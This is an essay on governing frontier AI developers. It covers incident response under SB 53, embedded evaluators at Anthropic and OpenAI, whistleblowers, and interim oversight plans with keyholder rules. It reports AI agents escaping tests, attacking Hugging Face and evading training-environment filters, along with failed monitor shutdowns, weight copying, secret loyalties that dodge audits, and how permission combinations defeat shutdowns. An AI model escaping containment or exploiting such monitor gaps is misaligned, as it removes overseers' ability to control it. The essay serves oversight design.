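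Overlapping authorities cost money, and their questions fall mostly to the engineers who have to fix the problem. SB 53 deals with this sensibly by letting California recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, which a developer can then follow instead. If the federal rule weakens, California must withdraw recognition.

Conflicting orders are harder to manage during an incident. One authority might tell a developer to delete stolen data immediately while another tells it to preserve the data as evidence. The authorities could agree beforehand not to order deletion until a court has a sealed copy.

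A company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the companies it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers cannot switch as easily, because Europe's law applies to products offered there wherever the developer is based, and a state can usually act against harm to its own residents. But developers can lobby for a more lenient authority to replace the others. WilmerHale notes that in late September, while Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse industry self-regulation.

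### Thirty days after an incident

Suppose a listed developer in San Francisco is testing a new version of a model it sells worldwide. On a Friday in January 2027, agents running on it escape and disrupt the computers of a hospital group in Los Angeles and Hamburg. Two patients are injured. The federal testing centre reads the developer's account over the weekend and announces on Monday that it will take no action.

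**Days 1 to 3.** If anyone is still in danger, SB 53 requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline comes later. But the developer may not yet know that its agents were responsible, so the hospital should call California's attorney general itself. The attorney general can ask a judge for a temporary order that stops the tests and preserves the logs. With sworn statements from the hospital and a technical expert, the judge could grant the order within two or three days.

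Several other authorities can act between days 4 and 10. If the developer has signed the European code, it should send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The AI Office can then demand documents and start testing the version on sale in Europe. If the company decides that the incident is material to investors, it has four business days to publish a notice. The SEC can suspend trading if it suspects that the company is hiding something. A congressional committee can call the chief executive to testify, and the Commerce Department's inspector general can ask for the centre's records of its decision.

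**Days 11 to 20.** The developer's full report reaches California's Office of Emergency Services by day 15. The office can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but cannot publish it or order the developer to do anything. Around this time, the judge holds a fuller hearing on whether the tests should stay suspended. The developer will probably argue that it has fixed the fault. The attorney general needs an independent expert who has inspected the repair, and should have asked the judge to include access for that expert in the first order.

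Between days 21 and 30, the committee may hold its hearing. The AI Office may be discussing restrictions with the developer, but it is unlikely to have imposed a fine or forced a withdrawal. California could sue for penalties under SB 53 if the developer reported late or broke its own framework. If the judge lets the order lapse, the tests can resume even though five other authorities are still investigating.

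## Embedded evaluators, corporate monitors and whistleblowers

In the hospital example, every authority starts from the developer's own account of what happened. People inside the company could give a fuller one: evaluators it has agreed to admit, a monitor placed there by a settlement or court order, or employees who report what they have seen. But whoever runs the company can often shut them out.

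### METR inside Anthropic

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The tests can also be short. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a record of its past work, describes three days of testing OpenAI's Astra model that produced no substantial evidence either way.

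In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

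METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the conclusions on trust.

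METR's access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was not false, but a regulator who had only that statement would have been less worried than Anthropic's staff had reason to be.

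Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and its team is small. The ties are a weakness, but they have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and this objection is harder to answer.

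METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). It relies on donations, and in late 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work (METR, 2025). By contrast, Anthropic will pay its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

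### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give much less access. They are with METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or sabotage; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who pays | How long |
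|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee can | Its conclusions, with some redactions | METR takes no payment | Ongoing |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions | METR takes no payment | One training run at first |
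| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings on released models only, with redactions | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Unclear |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. This restriction covers the kind of model involved in OpenAI's worst incident, when agents running on unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. However, the Safety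 and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential to the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the detailed terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that someone switched off a safety monitor for a week, but the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

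If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

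That is a fair defence of a first attempt that no law required, but the limits are already causing problems. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to tell whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

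Goodfire is the least like an overseer. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an interim authority should not count Goodfire as an independent source.

### If the leadership changes

Dismissing a chief executive would not automatically end any of these arrangements, because the company's contracts would remain in force. But a new leader, or one faction in a dispute, could cancel the evaluators' accounts in minutes and call it a security precaution. METR could protest publicly, and perhaps sue, but no US law requires Anthropic to keep outside evaluators. At OpenAI, a new chief executive could wait for Transluce's six weeks to end. They began in early December, and Transluce's plans for a longer assessment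 in 2027 are not final.

Evaluators who lose their access might also lose their evidence. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, and Transluce will work on devices that OpenAI provides. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR 2026). This is a sensible protection against leaks, but if Anthropic locked out the six people, few others at METR might know enough to brief a judge. An attorney general could at least subpoena the six to testify about what they remembered.

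OpenAI's assessors have a better route to someone with power than Anthropic's. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the SSC, which could probably order OpenAI to restore Transluce's access as a safety measure. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could only persuade or replace the directors it elected. Either company could fix the problem by agreeing now that only a committee of independent directors may suspend the evaluators' access, that the evaluators may announce a suspension the same day, and that an outside lawyer will hold a sealed copy of their notes.

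### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside checkers honest comes from a two-year trial at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

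The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was not due to the researchers picking better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest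 plants.

The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered. It would also be harder to repeat with AI. An engineer can put a second probe into a chimney, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A second team could still repeat some of the first team's tests and read a random sample of the same logs. Each year, a public body could also pick the evaluator at random from METR, Apollo and a few other qualified groups, instead of letting the developer choose. But with so few groups, each would soon have worked at every developer.

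### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors omits the laws that give those supervisors their powers. A US bank cannot refuse its examiners, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them rent-free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years to keep them from becoming too close to the plant's staff.

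Even examiners with these rights can miss serious problems. In 2012 traders in the London branch of JPMorgan's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners were working inside the bank at the time, but none in that office. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic are far fewer, so being able to choose where to look matters more. METR can choose where to look at OpenAI, but only within the one training run it is assessing.

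Some examiners who find a problem meet resistance from their own agency. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in May 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed said it fired her for her performance, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in excerpts broadcast in 2014, some examiners were strikingly deferential to the bank.

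The NRC had a similar problem at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to save the owner money. The NRC had an inspector inside the plant, but this did not help when the people who received the warning were reluctant to act.

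Host countries can also expel international inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002. That ended the inspections, but it also alerted the rest of the world. If a developer expelled its evaluators, outsiders would get a similar warning, provided that the evaluators were free to announce the expulsion.

### Monitors under US settlements

A company accused of a crime often accepts a monitor as part of a settlement with the Justice Department. The company normally proposes three candidates, the department picks one, and the company pays the monitor. The monitor can demand documents and interviews and recommend changes. If the company refuses, the monitor tells prosecutors, who can extend the settlement or bring charges.

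Siemens, the German engineering group, is the usual example of a successful monitorship. In 2008 it admitted to widespread bribery and accepted Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, as monitor for up to four years. He certified its anti-bribery programme, and the monitorship ended on schedule in 2012. Siemens had already replaced its chief executive and most of its top managers, which gave Waigel an advantage many monitors lack, because the new leaders wanted to distance themselves from the old ones. A new chief executive at a frontier developer might welcome a monitor for the same reason.

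Court-ordered monitoring of the California power company PG&E clearly failed. After a gas explosion killed eight people, a jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety laws. The court put it on probation for five years with an independent monitor. During that time its equipment started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people, according to William Alsup, the judge who supervised the probation. He gradually expanded the supervision from gas pipelines to power lines and tree cutting, but PG&E often resisted his orders. The law did not let him extend the probation beyond five years. When it ended in January 2022, he wrote that PG&E remained "a continuing menace to California".

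Monitors also depend on the administration in office. In 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to use them more sparingly and ended two monitorships at the mining company Glencore early. The public usually doesn't see what a monitor finds, either. A customer of HSBC persuaded a judge to release a monitor's report on the bank's controls against money laundering, but an appeals court ordered in 2017 that it stay secret. A judge who appoints a monitor for a developer should therefore require the monitor to report to the court and a state attorney general as well as to the Justice Department.

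### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that outsiders didn't think to ask about. Under California's SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

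SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A payroll clerk who came across a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law but not those who report a danger that is legal. SB 53 probably does not protect METR's staff, because they do not work for Anthropic.

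Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter. This schedule is too slow for a leadership crisis, when a report might also reach someone who has taken sides. An employee in that position should report directly to the attorney general.

European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco who reported to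 the AI Office and was then dismissed under Californian law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would cover contractors and former staff, protect reports of serious dangers that break no law, and prevent companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. Until it passes, people outside California must rely mainly on general state laws, or on securities law if the developer has misled investors. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the main securities statute protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC, so an employee is safer writing to the SEC before, or at the same time as, complaining to a manager.

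### Confidentiality agreements and dismissals

Confidentiality agreements discourage whistleblowing even when they cannot legally prevent it. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the story appeared, and he kept the shares.

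The SEC prohibits agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to it. Federal law also protects anyone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection should help embedded evaluators as well as employees. Speaking to the public is riskier. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir. She still testified before a Senate subcommittee the next month.

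Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had shared information with outside researchers, lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024. He said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns were not the reason for his dismissal. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

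Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three fired researchers had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack and that they published a letter answering the allegations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, while OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust".

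It is not yet clear who was right. A developer has good reason to forbid employees from passing secrets to whomever they trust, since the recipient may have poor security. But if the Journal's account is correct, SB 53 would probably not have protected the disclosure, however serious the danger, because a private safety organisation is not on the law's list of recipients. It might have protected the researchers if they had sent the same information to Attorney General Rob Bonta. They could still have a claim if they had also complained internally and could show that those complaints contributed to their dismissal.

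The dismissals may also make OpenAI's new assessors less effective. An employee who remembers the dismissals will hesitate to tell Apollo anything a manager has not approved. Letting employees speak privately to the assessors, with a written promise of no retaliation, would do OpenAI little harm if the assessors kept its technical secrets.

### What makes an outsider independent

In Gujarat, the plants had too much power over the people who were supposed to judge them. Who controls the money may matter more than where it comes from. US banks and nuclear plants pay most of the cost of their own supervision, but they cannot withhold their fees from an examiner they dislike. Developers could pay similar fees into a fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators. METR refuses payment from developers, but it still depends on them for access and would have much less to publish without it.

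A developer needs some say over which evaluators it admits, so that it can keep out a rival's engineer. OpenAI checks Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. But the same check could keep out a well-informed critic, so the company should have to give its reasons for rejecting someone, and somebody other than its managers, such as the SSC, should decide whether those reasons are good enough.

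An evaluator's protection from dismissal and right to publish matter most in a crisis. An evaluator the chief executive can remove has to consider whether reporting each finding is worth losing all future access. A right to publish makes removal more damaging to the company, but only if the evaluator can use it quickly. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. This is reasonable while engineers are still fixing a security flaw, but a delay could also keep a warning from the public until after a release.

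### A warning needs someone who can act

Duflo and her colleagues ran a second trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly, because the extra inspections mostly found moderate violations and the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme ones.

Silicon Valley Bank had the same problem on a larger scale. When it failed, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they knew.

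None of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop anything themselves, so they have to reach someone who can. If METR's team at Anthropic saw agents escaping from a test on a Saturday night, it could call the managers in charge. If the managers disagreed about the danger, or about who was in charge, the team could try the directors, who would have to meet and vote. At OpenAI, Transluce could call the SSC, which can halt a release and perhaps an internal test.

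A developer could give its evaluators the power to pause one test or release for 48 hours. The pause would then end unless a committee of independent directors extended it. False alarms would be expensive, and managers might respond by showing the evaluators less. Evaluators might also hesitate to use a power that could halt a billion-dollar training run. It would be safer to limit the pause to a short list of events, such as an escape from a test environment, a monitor that has stopped working, or an attempt to copy the model weights without approval from two authorised people. For anything else, the evaluators would need the name and phone number of a director or official who has the power to act and has agreed to take the call.

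## Writing an interim oversight plan before it is needed

A plan agreed in advance can specify who will receive an evaluator's urgent warning. The developer, the body that elects its directors, and a public authority such as a state attorney general should all sign it. Banks must file resolution plans, but no law requires anything similar from AI developers, so the signatories would have to bind themselves.

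The company should put its plan in a contract, because a public promise is too easy to withdraw. Anthropic pledged to pause development in some circumstances but backed away in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly let a company agree with its stockholders not to do certain things without someone's consent. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) both hold a special share, so either could sign such a contract. The public authority could sign a memorandum like the one California signed with OpenAI. The company should also repeat the main limits in its charter and ordinary bylaws, because emergency bylaws probably would not apply.

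Each developer should sign its own plan, because an agreement among rivals to pause together might lead to an antitrust lawsuit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Sam Altman's support for a general slowdown has already helped trigger one.

### Who starts it, and who takes over

To limit disputes, the parties could define the trigger as a list of events that anyone can check, such as the dismissal of the chief executive, two people claiming that office, or the loss of half the directors within a week. Alternatively, they could let any two of the three signatories declare that ordinary oversight has failed. That would cover events nobody thought to list, but it would also let two signatories combine against the third. A sensible compromise is for a listed event to start a 72-hour freeze automatically and for any longer freeze to require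 a vote.

The plan needs a separate trigger for regulatory capture, since a captured agency will not report itself. It could name a second authority, preferably in another state, to take over if the first fails to answer an incident report within 48 hours. Nobody would then have to prove capture during an emergency. An agency that missed the deadline might only be overworked, but losing this one task would do it little harm.

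The next clause covers deputies, whom the parties can identify by post or by name. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people with senior roles in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. A list of names from the spring might have been useless by August. Designating a post such as "head of security" still works after a resignation, but the holder may be the dismissed chief executive's closest ally. Named people can practise, be checked for conflicts of interest and agree in advance to serve, which Mira Murati never clearly did in 2023. The developer could designate posts, then ask each holder and two replacements to sign an acceptance every quarter. Anyone who refused would come off the list before a crisis began.

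### What stops, and what outsiders can see

A plan can forbid everything outside the ordinary course of business, or it can list forbidden acts. Judges already know the first approach from status quo orders, and it leaves few gaps, but it would let a disputed release go ahead as ordinary business. A list could forbid releases, new or larger training runs, copying weights, changing who has administrator rights, deleting logs, selling control, and any agreement with the dismissed person. Payroll, security repairs and existing customer services would continue.

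To check that the company is obeying, the interim authority needs access to the company's systems and records. Accounts for reading the company's logs could be set up before a crisis and start working within minutes of the trigger, but they would also give hackers another way in. It would be safer for an outside lawyer to hold sealed copies of key records and open them only after the trigger, but those copies would not show anything that happened after they were made. Live accounts are probably worth the extra risk if they stay locked until two people open them.

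### Pay, money, publicity and an end date

The company could pay essential staff a bonus for staying. If 200 people each earned $1 million a year, a bonus of half their usual pay for 90 days would cost about $25 million. Guaranteeing what staff already expect, including their share awards and any planned share sale, would cost less. It might also calm more people, since OpenAI's staff had reason to fear losing a share sale in 2023. Deputies need legal protection too. The company can promise to cover their costs or buy insurance, which would still pay if the faction they had opposed took control. Neither the promise nor the insurance should cover theft or deliberate harm.

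The interim authority's costs are small enough to pay in advance. The most dependable option is for the company to put cash in an account its managers cannot touch. A bank's letter of credit ties up less cash but lapses unless someone renews it. Neither would cover a frontier developer's bill for computing power, so the suppliers should agree to continue service for 90 days even if a payment is late.

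The disclosure clause can require an immediate announcement or allow a few days of secrecy. Secrecy helps while engineers fix a security flaw, but news of a chief executive's dismissal will probably leak within a day. The company could announce within six hours who is in charge and which activities have stopped, and withhold technical details until they are safe to publish.

Finally, the plan can end on a fixed date or after an event, such as the valid appointment of a new chief executive. A fixed date prevents another eighteen-year conservatorship but, unlike an event, could return power to a company that is still in chaos. The parties could end the plan after the event or after 90 days, whichever comes first. People who hold power under the plan should have no vote on renewing it.

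### Halting a run, withdrawing a model and copying weights

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a developer can stop much of its own research at short notice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each job before it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results on tasks) for the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold when the pause ended.

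The same document usefully makes pausing the default. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the models it covers.

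In the next escape, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later restarted the work under tighter controls, which KSL describes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

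OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of any model in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it covers.

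Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but public services have separate shutdown procedures. Control Room works by blocking model output, which reinforcement learning needs. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of data, mostly doesn't need that output, so a plan should identify who can stop a pretraining run and how.

OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During a leadership crisis, each review could require a signature from someone outside management. We can't tell from any of this whether engineers would obey a halt order from a disputed leader, because nobody was contesting who ran OpenAI during its pauses.

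Using any of these powers should eventually require more than one person. Otherwise, a lone employee could sell a copy of the weights, or shut down a service and demand concessions to restore it. But waiting for a second person's approval at 3 a.m. could let a dangerous run continue. The table gives one possible set of rules for keyholders, the people whose approval the company's systems would require. The company, its controlling body and the public authority would each choose two keyholders.

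| Act | Keyholders needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | One for four hours, then two from different groups | A short pause does little harm, but a long one can be a weapon |
| Withdraw a public model | Two from different groups | Hospitals and other customers may depend on it |
| Restart a run or release a model | Three, one from each group | Neither side in a dispute can resume risky work alone |
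| Copy or move weights | Three, one from each group | Nobody can recall a copy |

Software has to enforce these rules, because an angry engineer may ignore a written policy. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The speed limit leaves more time to respond, since two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to leave at 100 megabits per second, compared with about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

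### What cloud suppliers could do

A cloud supplier can enforce a freeze from outside the company. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older description of its systems, describes both its research computing and its staff log-ins as running on Microsoft's Azure service. A supplier in that position could preserve logs, block changes to administrator rights and stop large transfers of data, even if the company's own security team were divided.

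A computing supplier could switch off a training run, though perhaps only as a last resort. The parties could limit suppliers to preserving evidence and blocking transfers, which carries little risk for customers. They could also let suppliers halt computing, which would help if the company's own system failed, as OpenAI's did in September. A supplier with that power should use it only when two keyholders from different groups order it to, and should keep public services running unless the order covers them.

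The order has to reach every supplier. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *GPT Infra Technical Program Manager* mentions capacity from large cloud companies, shared data centres and other outside operators. A faction needs only one copy of the weights, so the plan should include a confidential list of every place that holds one.

Suppliers should not choose which side to support, because several of them, such as Microsoft and SpaceX, also invest in developers or compete with them. Their contracts should therefore specify whose signatures to accept and protect them from lawsuits if they obey a valid order.

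### How a faction or a government could misuse the plan

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials that coups have traditionally needed. It describes three risks: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, models with secret loyalties, and powerful capabilities available to only a few people. An interim oversight plan could worsen the third, because it gives a few people unusual access just when the normal checks have failed.

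*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. Without outside oversight, they could start using it to gain power for themselves. Keyholders and interim managers could do the same. The plan should let them stop or approve other people's work, but not use an unreleased model, remove its safeguards or retrain it. If an interim manager needs a model for ordinary work, an outside evaluator should be able to read the logs.

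A model's secret loyalties are hard to detect from outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) built models with hidden loyalties and asked auditors to find them without seeing the models' inner workings. The auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still usually failed. Monitoring the training data reliably found the planted examples. A freeze should therefore preserve training data as well as emails and minutes, and the evaluator should be able to inspect the training data.

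A faction might also trigger the plan deliberately. Four directors who wanted to block a rival's project could dismiss the chief executive to start a freeze. This tactic is less attractive if the freeze binds everyone, including the new leaders, and if the directors who caused it cannot vote to extend it.

A hostile government is harder to guard against because a public authority has to sign the plan. The authority's keyholders should be able to refuse a release or restart but not order one, and they should have no right to take the weights or change the model. The other two groups should be able to proceed without them if they give no written safety reason within 48 hours, and the company should be able to ask a judge to review any reason they give. These limits would have mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but they would not stop a government from using its other powers,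 such as export controls.

The signatories should also read all the emergency powers together, even if different lawyers drafted them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses by hand a theoretical system with five AI agents and four emergency permissions. No single permission let a stopped job run again, but seven of the sixteen possible combinations did.

The temptation to seize the company exists with or without an interim plan, though some directors may conclude that having no plan is safer. Without one, control in a crisis may go to whoever already has the passwords. Giving the plan narrow powers and a short duration leaves a faction less to capture.

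### An illustration: Northmere's first 72 hours

Northmere is an invented frontier developer with 2,400 employees and seven directors, four of them elected by a trust with five trustees. Three suppliers run its computers. Its plan has six keyholders, following the rules above, and four of the five trustees must vote to extend the freeze. Everything in the table is illustrative.

| Hour | What happens | Vote, headcount or deadline |
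|---|---|---|
| 0 | On a Tuesday morning, six directors meet and dismiss the chief executive, who is one of them | Four to two; the freeze will end at hour 72 |
| 1 | The chief operating officer, who had signed an acceptance, becomes interim chief executive, and the company secretary notifies the keyholders, suppliers and attorney general | Five of six keyholders reply |
| 2 | A keyholder pauses the largest training run, and another from a different group confirms | Confirmation was due by hour 6 |
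| 3 | Two suppliers freeze administrator rights, but the third has only the dismissed chief executive on its contact form and refuses | Two of three suppliers |
| 5 | The company tells staff and the public who is in charge and what has stopped | Due by hour 6 |
| 12 | Employees publish a letter demanding the chief executive's return | 900 of 2,400 sign |
| 14 | An engineer starts copying two terabytes of weights from the third supplier at 100 megabits per second | 44 hours to finish |
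| 20 | The third supplier accepts the keyholders' order and cuts off the transfer | About 14 per cent copied |
| 26 | Managers count the essential staff still at work | 150 of 200; the plan needs 120 |
| 48 | The interim chief executive asks to release a new model on schedule, but both of the trust's keyholders refuse because tests are incomplete | One approval from each group needed |
| 71 | The trustees extend the freeze to day 30 | Four to none, with one standing aside |

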